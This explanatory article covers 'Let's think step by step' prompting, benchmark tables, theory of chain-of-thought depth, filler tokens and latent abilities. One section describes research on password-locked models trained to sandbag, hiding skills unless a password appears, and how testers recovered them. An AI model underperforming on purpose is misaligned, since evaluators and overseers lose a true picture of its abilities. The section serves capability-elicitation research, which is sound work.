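### The two-stage procedure on one question

Kojima and colleagues published several outputs for one MultiArith question. The task is to work out how long Megan's candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her older sister, and eats 8 a day.

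After the plain zero-shot prompt, which ends with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model continued with "3 days", which is wrong.

With "Let's think step by step." in place of that cue, the model wrote that Megan had 16 pieces in total and would have to divide them into two days of eight pieces each. A scoring program can't reliably pick the answer out from the other numbers in that text, so the method runs the model a second time with the reasoning and an answer cue in the prompt. In this second run, the model continued with "2".

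Both tests used the same weights and greedy decoding, so lucky sampling can't explain the difference. But in the second test, the model also produced dozens of extra tokens before answering. Those tokens are probably the main reason for the improvement, as the last parts of this section explain.

The method got some answers wrong because the software stopped each output at 128 tokens. In one problem, Wendy has nine chocolate bars priced at $3 each and sells all but three. The model began setting up an algebra problem, reached the limit and answered $12 instead of $18.

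### Arithmetic, symbolic and logical results

The main experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the plain zero-shot prompt and with the added phrase.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Questions | Plain prompt | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | Easy arithmetic problems | 508 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
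| AddSub | Easy addition and subtraction | 395 | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| MultiArith | Multi-step arithmetic | 600 | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | Harder multi-step arithmetic | 1,319 | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQUA-RAT | Algebra, five choices | 254 | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 1,000 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| Last Letters | Join the last letters of four names | 500 | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Coin Flip | Track a coin through four people | 500 | 12.8 | 91.4 |
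| Date Understanding | Work out a date, six choices | 369 | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | Track three swapped objects, three choices | 750 | 31.3 | 52.4 |

On GSM8K, the phrase raised the number of correct answers from about 137 to about 537 out of 1,319. It made little difference on SingleEq and lowered the AddSub score by 2.6 points, which Kojima and colleagues expected because those problems don't need several steps. Scores on the two commonsense benchmarks, which the table omits, did not improve either.

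Guessing makes some of these gains look larger or smaller than they are. A model that guesses on the three-choice Shuffled Objects questions scores about 33%, so the plain prompt brought out no measurable ability there. The later score of 52.4% is what a model would get by solving about 29% of the questions and guessing the rest. The same calculation gives 17% for the later AQUA-RAT score. The plain Coin Flip score of 12.8% is partly due to the answer cue, so 50% is a fairer starting point. Guessing affects Last Letters least because a model can hardly guess a four-letter string, and the score there rose from one correct answer in 500 to 288.

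The phrase also did better than ordinary solved examples. With eight of them, text-davinci-002 scored about 34% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K, less than half its scores with the phrase alone. Eight examples with the reasoning written out did better than the phrase, reaching 93.0% and 48.7%. With only two such examples, the model scored 41.3% on GSM8K, almost the same as with the phrase. Most of the gain therefore came when the model wrote out its reasoning, whether the phrase or the examples prompted it.

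Worked examples helped much less when they came from a different kind of task. With examples from a multiple-choice commonsense benchmark, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% with the added sentence and no examples. This counts against the idea that any display of careful reasoning leads the model to reason carefully. The added sentence also has the advantage that testers can use it unchanged from task to task.

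Kojima and colleagues repeated four of the arithmetic tests on PaLM 540B. The added sentence raised its score from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, and from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQUA-RAT. On SVAMP, PaLM scored 63.1% with or without it. They then sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This raised the score to 80.5% on SVAMP and 70.1% on GSM8K, so the scores from one chain of thought per question had substantially understated what PaLM could do.

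### Whether the written steps led to the answers

A model could write plausible reasoning that had nothing to do with its answer. To check the reasoning, Kojima and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen MultiArith solutions in which the phrase had led to the right answer. The reasoning was correct in 47 of them and faulty in three.

Some of the model's errors suggest that its written reasoning caused its answers, which correct reasoning next to a correct answer doesn't prove. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has four left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly worked out that the ride cost him $81, but then subtracted this from the $117 he had spent on all the tickets and gave $36 as its answer. Unnecessary steps like this appeared in 10% of the 50 wrong solutions that the team read, compared with 2.4% with worked examples.

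### Sixteen phrases compared

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 to see whether the wording "step by step" mattered or any extra sentence would help.

| Kind of phrase | Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reasoning | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| | First, | 77.3 |
| | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
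| | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| | Let's think | 57.5 |
| | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
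| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Unrelated | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

With no added phrase, the score was 17.7%. Each of the nine phrases that encourage reasoning raised it by at least 28 points, while none of the other seven raised it by more than about one. The phrase that Reynolds and McDonell had proposed in 2021 raised it to 72.2%, so anyone who had measured that phrase's effect could have found a large gain.

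The word "First," did almost as well as the best phrase, and the difference of about eight questions out of 600 could easily be chance. The word contains no advice about reasoning, but the first step of an explanation usually follows it. This suggests that a phrase works by making the model likely to continue with a worked solution, and that the model doesn't have to understand the phrase as an instruction.

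"Let's think step by step" scored highest of 16 phrases tested on the same questions that supply its headline score, so that score probably has a small upward bias. The bias can't account for a gain of 61 points, since the next-best phrases did nearly as well and "Let's think step by step" also raised scores on other benchmarks. A larger concern is that a tester could easily have picked one of the weaker phrases. Someone who tried only "The answer is after the proof" would have found a gain of 28 points, less than half of what the best phrase produced.

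Kojima and colleagues urged researchers to explore "the enormous zero-shot knowledge hidden inside LLMs" (large language models) before building training sets or writing solved examples. They thought their own phrase elicited broad abilities such as logical reasoning, while prompts made for one task elicit narrow skills. They also thought the models were unlikely to be simply repeating memorised answers.

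The results give good support to the last point, because the team generated the Last Letters and Coin Flip questions from randomly chosen names, so the exact questions and answers are very unlikely to have been in the training text. The support for "broad" abilities is weaker. All the tasks that improved were short puzzles with a definite answer, and nearly all of them break into small, easy steps. The results show that the phrase worked across several kinds of puzzle, but not that it would work across most cognitive work.

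### Larger models and models without instruction training

Multi-step problems had disappointed people who expected larger models to do better at everything. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 2.1% with 8 billion weights, 7.0% with 62 billion and 12.5% with 540 billion when it had to answer immediately. With the added sentence, the scores were 2.4%, 10.5% and 43.0%. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion weights therefore raised the score by 5.5 percentage points with the plain prompt and 32.5 with the added sentence.

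*NN Inner Monologue* calls this "hidden scaling". Anyone who looked only at the plain scores would have concluded that larger models were only slightly better at mathematics, when they were much better. The phrase revealed no hidden ability in the smallest models. With it, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT scored between 1% and 3% on MultiArith, slightly less than without it.

OpenAI had given text-davinci-002 instruction training, so the experiment could show the effect of that training as much as the contents of the pretrained model. Google's PaLM had no instruction training, which partly answers this objection. The paper's appendix addresses it more directly with the original GPT-3, which also had no instruction training. The next table compares the original GPT-3 with two later versions on MultiArith. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the later versions, but Kojima and colleagues inferred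 from the names that they were the largest in their series.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3, 175 billion weights | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight solved examples | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The phrase raised the original GPT-3 from about 20 correct answers to 114 out of 600. This is a real effect in a model trained only to predict text, but the model still got four in five questions wrong. The widely cited jump of 61 points depended on instruction training, while the original model gained less than 16 points. Using the 61-point figure to measure the hidden ability that came from pretraining alone overstates it about fourfold.

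The bottom row shows that eight worked examples brought the original GPT-3 to 44.3%, more than twice what the phrase got from the same weights. With text-davinci-001, however, the phrase beat the worked examples by 11 points. A ranking of prompts for one model may not hold for its successor, even when the two have nearly the same name.

Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked public information about the training data, but noted that OpenAI did not mention anything specially made for multi-step reasoning in its published description of its instruction training. However, that description covers an earlier stage of the work, and text-davinci-002 used data collected up to June 2021. The next section considers how much of the model's ability came from pretraining.

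### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model such as GPT-3 is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers. The input passes through the stack once for each token the model produces. Because the layers run in order, the model can perform at most 96 of these steps in sequence before it produces a token, however hard the question is. It processes all the words of the prompt in parallel, which increases the total amount of computation but not the number of sequential steps.

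Each token the model writes brings another pass through all 96 layers, so 100 tokens of reasoning before the answer allow up to 9,600 layer operations in sequence. Reynolds and McDonell compared this written reasoning to a test-taker's scratch paper, which the model can't use if it has to give its verdict in the first token.

The Shuffled Objects questions show why the order of operations matters. In one of them, three people start with one ball each: Alice's is green, Bob's is purple and Claire's is blue. Bob and Alice swap, then Claire and Bob, then Bob and Alice again. The task is to work out which ball Bob has at the end.

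After the first swap, Alice has purple and Bob has green. The second swap gives Claire the green ball and Bob the blue one. The third gives Alice blue and Bob purple, so the answer is purple. Each swap depends on the result of the one before. A model that answers immediately has to do all three updates in a single pass, while one that writes them down can do one update at a time and read the current state from its last sentence. With the added sentence, text-davinci-002 wrote out these three updates and chose purple.

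Written steps can also carry an error forward. In one Coin Flip question, a coin starts heads up. Caroline flips it, then Demetrius flips it, Fidel leaves it alone, and Solomon flips it. The model correctly wrote that the coin was tails up after Caroline and heads up after Demetrius. Then it made its only mistake, writing that Fidel did not flip the coin, so it "remains tails up". It correctly reversed this for Solomon's flip and answered that the coin was still heads up, when it was actually tails up.

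*NN Inner Monologue* uses a simple model of multi-step problems. If a problem has n steps, all of which must be right, and each succeeds independently with probability P, the chance of a correct answer is P^n. With five steps, a 90% success rate per step gives 59%, and 99% gives 95%. The same formula helps explain why the scaling curves turn so steeply. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 3% of five-step problems, and at 70% it still solves only 17%. Steady improvement on single steps barely raises the final score until the steps are fairly reliable, and then the score rises quickly. This would also explain why the phrase did nothing for small models, which may have made too many errors per step to benefit from writing the steps down.

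The formula is only a rough guide, because two errors can cancel out, as they would in the coin question, and a model can correct an earlier mistake. It also doesn't explain why models fail to write out steps unprompted when this would help them so much. *NN Inner Monologue* speculates that most people who write an answer in the training text don't show all their working, so the most probable continuation of a question is an immediate answer, which the model then has to guess.

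### What theorists have proved about written steps

Two papers from 2023 proved formal versions of the argument about depth. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Guhao Feng and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network GPT-3 is. One task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions with brackets, using whole numbers modulo a fixed prime. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer directly cannot solve such expressions at every length, even if its size grows polynomially with the length. They also proved that a transformer of constant size can solve expressions of any length if it writes the derivation step by step. Both results also hold for systems of linear equations.

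The impossibility result assumes that the network does its arithmetic with limited precision, so the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It also assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists accept. TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can compute majorities. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and evaluating bracketed expressions is among its hardest problems.

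In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. If that number grows with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little over answering at once. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers with a small change to the standard design can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of inputs that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise by reading from left to right. Following swaps among a fixed number of people is such a task, since the machine only has to remember who holds what. If the number of tokens may grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

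These theorems show that written reasoning can add computing power, which a change of wording alone could not do. This supports the hidden-abilities argument in part, because some zero-shot failures came from a test format that ruled out the computation the problem needed. It also complicates the argument, because the system that succeeds is the model plus its written notes and extra passes, and a test that doesn't allow them measures a different system.

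The theorems are less useful for explaining why text-davinci-002 failed in practice. They describe what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas the problem about Megan's candy takes only one addition and one division, for which 96 layers should be plenty. The coin puzzle doesn't need serial work at any length, because a network could count all the flips at once and check whether the total is even. A direct solution to both problems was possible in principle, but training had not produced one that worked reliably. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. So limited depth is a proven handicap on long problems, but the better explanation for failures on the short problems in these benchmarks is that the models had learned to do single steps in text far more reliably than several steps without writing them out.

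Stronger models still seem to depend on written steps for longer work. A 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues estimates that frontier models can solve three-minute problems without a chain of thought at a 50% success rate, according to the summary in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*.

### From a prompt to a training method

Users had to ask for step-by-step reasoning in 2020 and 2022, but developers soon began to train models to produce it by default. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, training on reasoning that models had written themselves was standard by 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, such as correct solutions. Other laboratories followed, though people still treated these "large reasoning models" as a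 novelty in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Such a model reasons in steps whether or not the user asks, so adding the phrase makes much less difference.

Gamers on the forum 4chan have a good claim to have found the trick first, since their dialogues of July 2020 came about 18 months before Wei's paper. In an April 2026 article for The Atlantic, the journalist Alex Reisner credited them with all this and described the industry as just copying them, but that leaves out much of the later work. The early dialogues needed a patient person to steer them, the 2022 experiments showed that a fixed sentence could replace that person on several benchmarks, and reinforcement learning could improve the reasoning itself as well as bring it out.

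The explanation from fixed depth may also need revising for the newest models. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the step-by-step sequence of most reasoning models. The account is third-hand, since Slashdot quoted TechCrunch, which cited The Information. If the technique lets a network reuse its layers before it produces a token, as the name suggests, the number of layers would no longer fix the amount of serial work per token. Such a model could then do some of the reasoning internally that GPT-3 could do only in writing.

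## Whether the ability was in the model before the prompt

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt let text-davinci-002 solve hundreds of problems that it had failed, with no change to its weights. In one sense, then, the ability was already in the model. But people call an ability "latent" in three different situations, and evidence for one often neither confirms nor rules out the other two.

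### Three meanings of "latent"

A model may be able to answer correctly in a single pass, without writing anything first, if the question comes in a better form. When Brockman put commas in the numbers, GPT-3 still had to answer immediately, but it got several times as many sums right.

A model may need to use more tokens to show an ability. The same weights produce the right answer, but only if the model writes intermediate steps or makes several attempts. Multi-step arithmetic in text-davinci-002 is an example.

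An ability may also appear only after a little training, when no prompt that anyone has tried works but training on a few examples changes the weights slightly and produces good performance. The trained model is strictly a new one, but one can argue that the ability was latent in the original because such brief training could not have built it from nothing.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that covers the first two situations. A model "exhibits" a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It "possesses" the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability itself. The capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know such a prompt, though it may be familiar to someone else.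 Abilities that appear only after training do not count as hidden.

| Test | What the tester changes | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, immediate answer | The form of the question | Available in a single pass |
| Repeated question or meaningless extra tokens | The length of the input, with no new information | Available without written steps |
| Reasoning phrase or different decoding | What the model writes before it answers | Reachable with more tokens |
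| Many attempts and a checker | The number of tries | Reachable with more tokens and outside help in choosing |
| A few training examples | The weights, slightly | Reachable after a little training |

These situations also require different resources. Once somebody has found a better wording, using it takes no extra computing power, while written steps take more on every question. Training requires access to the weights and good examples.

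### How much a short phrase can carry

The prompt might have supplied the ability. We can put an upper limit on how much it supplied by counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice among 16 phrases supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

With the best of the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tested, the model answered 366 more of the 600 MultiArith questions correctly. Choosing one of 16 phrases conveys at most four bits of information. If each answer were one of a hundred equally likely numbers, an answer key for those 366 questions would take about 2,400 bits, so the choice of phrase could not have supplied the answers.

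Luck in picking the best phrase can't explain the gain either. If all 16 phrases were useless and the model had an independent 17.7% chance of answering each question correctly with any of them, the best-scoring phrase would beat the average by only about 17 questions, or just under 3 percentage points.

Choosing one of the team's 16 phrases takes only 4 bits, but the phrase could carry more because the team chose those 16 from all possible sentences. "Let's think step by step." is about seven tokens long, and GPT-3's list of about 50,000 tokens allows at most 15.6 bits per token, so the phrase can carry at most about 110 bits. That is still far too few to encode the ability.

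A better objection is that a prompt too short to contain the answers could still contain a method. For example, "Count the flips and check whether the number is even" solves every Coin Flip question. But "Let's think step by step" contains no such method, because it doesn't mention coins, letters or arithmetic, and it helped with all three. Even a short rule would help only a model that could already carry it out, so the individual skills, such as adding and keeping track of who holds which ball, must have come from the weights.

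Longer prompts are harder to judge because they may supply an ability rather than reveal it. Eight worked examples of 100 tokens each could hold up to 12,500 bits, and the people who write them know how to do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of word-by-word translation from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the knowledge being tested.

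Most long prompts fall between these two cases. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that the quality and length of the worked examples could substantially change reasoning scores, and that longer examples generally helped. The longer examples might have taught the model something or might only have encouraged it to write more. The same uncertainty applies to the original GPT-3, which scored 19.0% on MultiArith with the phrase and 44.3% with eight worked examples. We can safely attribute the gain from the phrase to the weights, but the examples may have supplied part of the other 25 points.

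There is most reason to suspect that a prompt supplied the ability itself when software has tuned the prompt against a test. Each right-or-wrong grade gives the software up to one bit of information, so after 5,000 graded attempts the prompt could in principle carry thousands of bits about those questions. Testers can check for stored answers by trying new questions, and for a method that works on only one kind of problem by trying a related task.

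### Reasoning paths that greedy decoding misses

The cleanest way to rule out help from a reasoning prompt is to leave it out. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave pretrained models only the question, between the labels "Q:" and "A:". They changed the decoding instead, starting one answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continuing each greedily.

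One test question asks what 16 glasses cost if a glass is $5 and every second one costs 60% of that price. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60 under greedy decoding. When its answer began with its tenth-choice token instead, the model took the full price of 16 glasses, subtracted the discount on eight of them, and reached the correct $64. The model could produce the solution, but greedy decoding did not show it.

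The software also needed a way to pick the right answer out of ten without seeing the answer key. For each token of the final answer, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, then averaged these gaps. The average was 0.029 for the $60 answer and 0.994 for the $64 one. When they checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K by hand, 88% of the answers with the widest gap included a chain of thought. On those questions, choosing the answer with the widest gap scored 72%, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for choosing by the probability of the whole output.

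The table gives their results on the full GSM8K test, as percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Most common of ten sampled answers | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, widest gap | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Greedy decoding with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Ten first tokens with that prompt, answers pooled | 48.4 | 87.0 |

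With the new decoding, PaLM-2 Large came close to the 67.8% scored by its instruction-trained version. The method used no hints about reasoning and no information from the answer key, so this is strong evidence that pretraining alone had given the model the ability to solve many of these problems. Because the immediate answers were still wrong, the result supports the view that the ability was reachable with more tokens, not that it was available in a single pass.

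The method also showed the limits of the ability. On coin-flip problems involving two people, it raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With three people, accuracy rose only from 53% to 57%, and with four from 48% to 55%, close to guessing. The model often wrote out the steps but failed to track the coin's state. It tended to work through arithmetic expressions from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Wang and Zhou found that correct paths were common when a problem took one or two steps and hard to find when it took three or more.

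On such artificial puzzles, they concluded that worked examples played more of a "teaching" role. In a puzzle about who is lying, for instance, the examples showed the model how to record each person's status after every statement, and it copied the pattern. This is direct evidence for the worry about long prompts, because the same kind of prompt can bring out an ability on school arithmetic and supply part of it on an unfamiliar puzzle.

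### Extra tokens that carry no reasoning

A chain of thought gives a model both the content of the steps and extra computation from the added tokens. Researchers can separate the two effects by replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots. If the dots help as much as the written steps do, the model was computing the answer internally.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this can happen. They trained small transformers with four layers and 34 million weights on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, because 7+2+1 and 5+2+3 both end in zero. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, models that had a row of dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy, while models that had to answer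 immediately reached 66%, which is close to chance.

The dots worked because the task splits into independent parts. The network can add a different pair of strings at each dot, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes the sum. To check that the model was computing at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

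However, the models learned this only under special training. Half of their training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs, in a form that the network could compute in parallel. With dots alone in training, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. When the training examples showed ordinary reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, eight of nine runs failed to benefit from dots. Dots also can't overcome the limit on serial depth, because they pass through the same fixed stack of layers and carry no result forward as text.

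Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Later results are mixed. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reported gains of up to 12.4 points on two multiple-choice tests, mostly in smaller models. That figure is the best result across several types and amounts of filler, so it probably overstates the benefit, and more than 64 tokens of one type made most of the models much worse. *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no average effect across many benchmarks from any amount of filler.

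The average seems to hide differences between tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that every type of filler helped on a variable-counting task, but none helped on an arithmetic task, where accuracy stayed near zero. On multiplication, the result depended on the type of filler. Filler never matched a normal chain of thought, and some of its effect came from shifting the model into a different mode of behaviour. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides the best evidence that large models sometimes compute at the filler tokens, because it recovered intermediate values of multi-step problems from the models' activations there.

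Repeating the question is a similar test, since a second copy adds no information. In *Think Fast*, one extra copy gave a small average improvement for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models, though repetition made results worse on one benchmark. Further copies, up to 50, gave no additional improvement. A second copy may help because a transformer processes text from left to right. In the first copy, the request at the end comes after the facts, but in the second copy the model can process the facts again with the request already in its context.

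Together, these tests suggest that large models have slightly more single-pass ability than a plain question reveals. The gap is small compared with the gains from written reasoning, so most of the benefit of "step by step" prompts must come from what the steps contain.

### Concepts that a model learns before prompts reach them

The strongest claim about hidden abilities is that a model can have one that no ordinary prompt brings out. To test this, researchers need complete control over the model's training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked the models for a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training pictures.

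They saved copies of each model during training and tried three ways of getting the picture. One was the ordinary input, which describes size and colour. Another exaggerated the colour in that input, for example by raising its blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green. The third added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as blue, inside the network.

Both the exaggerated input and the internal change began to work at about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary input began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. Park and colleagues concluded that the models first learned to combine size and colour and only later learned to connect the ordinary input to that ability. To support this, they took the part of the network that reads the input from a finished model and put it into earlier copies, which could then draw the circle from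 about the 6,000-step point.

The result also held to some extent for photographs. A model trained on celebrity portraits that included no women in hats had not produced a woman in a hat from ordinary prompts after two million training steps. Changing the model internally could produce one, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps.

This experiment proves that a model can have an ability without showing it, and that this gap can last for a whole training run. It gives little idea of how common such gaps are in language models. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is simple and their data mainly synthetic. Their image models also took a few numbers as input, whereas people can phrase a request to a language model in an enormous number of ways, so abilities that no phrasing reaches should be rarer. One of the two methods that brought out the ability was a stronger version of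 the ordinary input, so a better prompt could have closed part of the gap.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a few natural cases were known in which elicitation failed to reveal a language model's abilities, so they created their own. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

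Prompting did little to reveal the model's mathematical ability. Solved examples in the prompt did not raise its score on competition mathematics, and neither did two simple tricks that users had found for getting around restrictions. Guesses at the password worked only if they were very close to it. A tester using only prompts would have concluded that the model was weak at mathematics, though its creators knew it wasn't.

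A little training worked much better. On programming and mathematics problems, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach competition mathematics, so, as with the phrase, the ability must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the correct letter out of four gives only two bits of information, while a full solution shows the model what kind of answer to write.

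Training on algebra also restored performance in geometry, and training on either programming or mathematics improved performance in the other, even when each subject had its own password. This is another sign that the training elicited existing abilities, because lessons in one subject would not normally teach another.

The method worked less well when the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level. When there were no good solutions and the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the programming ability if the locked model still sometimes succeeded. If it almost never produced a correct answer, there was little to reward, and the ability often stayed hidden.

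These models may be easier to unlock than models whose abilities were not hidden on purpose. Their creators trained them to do the tasks well shortly before hiding the skill, so it was probably still easy to recover. On two of the four main tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that almost any change to the model partly restored the skill. In a small experiment with a model that had learned the password from the start of its training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

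Even so, testers can use the experiment as a check. If a model fails under many prompts and also fails after training on a few dozen good solutions, it is much less likely to have a hidden ability. If its score jumps after a handful of examples and then levels off, the examples probably revealed an ability it already had. Steady improvement over many thousands of examples suggests instead that the training taught it the ability.

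### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Reasoning models such as o1 go through far more training than this, and researchers disagree about what that training does. In the usual method, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If this mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, base models were better reasoners than their scores suggested. If it builds new ability, the rise in scores is ordinary progress and is little evidence about hidden abilities.

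Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt (pass@1) will usually fail, but 128 attempts have a 72% chance of including a success.

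With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve almost every competition problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made successful reasoning more frequent without extending it to new problems, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

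The team anticipated the objection that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one 12% of the time. The team therefore read the solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. The team found the same pattern in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. However, the programming and image experiments mostly compared trained models with instruction-trained ones, so only the mathematics results are direct evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

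A deeper problem with pass@k is that it counts a question as solved if any answer is right, but somebody has to know which one that is. Picking one answer out of 128 can take up to 7 bits of information for every question, while a researcher who picks one phrase out of 16 uses 4 bits for the whole benchmark. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge its practical use, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But a base model that solves a question once in a hundred tries, and can't tell which try succeeded, has the ability in a much weaker sense than a model that solves it every time.

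*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) avoids this problem because its method returns one answer and uses no checker. The method assumes that a base model's more probable outputs tend to contain better reasoning. It aims to sample from a "power distribution", which raises the probability of each complete output to a power and rescales the results, making probable outputs even more likely. If the only two outputs have probabilities of 60% and 40%, using the fourth power changes them to about 84% and 16%. Nobody can compute this for every possible output, so the software repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and accepts or rejects each change according to the probabilities.

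Karan and Du report that, with their method, a base model with no extra training matched and sometimes beat a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning algorithm when each gave one answer per question. This is better evidence for Yue and colleagues' view than pass@k is, since the information came entirely from the base model. The method uses more computation per answer. Others have since built on the idea, and by June 2026 *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) had compared its own version with Karan and Du's method and three newer ones. Its tests used models with about 7 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show whether the result holds for the largest systems.

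### The case that training adds something new

Reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues point out that programs trained this way on games such as Go have found new strategies and surpassed people. They suggest that language models may have lacked good ways to explore, or tasks that involve many rounds of interaction with an environment. They also leave open whether much more training would take a model past its base model. When they let a model make 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

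Counting bits also doesn't settle whether the model already had the ability. In one experiment, the training set had 2,000 problems with eight attempts at each, so marking every attempt right or wrong could supply up to 16,000 bits per round. Over many rounds, that is plenty of information to teach a method, unlike the few bits in a short phrase.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, and its full title adds "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum presents training problems in a planned order, typically from easier to harder. The order could matter because ordinary reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model already finds sometimes. If the model can solve easy problems, training on them may make slightly harder ones solvable, and then harder ones still. The model could eventually solve problems that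 its base would almost never solve, although each step began with something it could already do.

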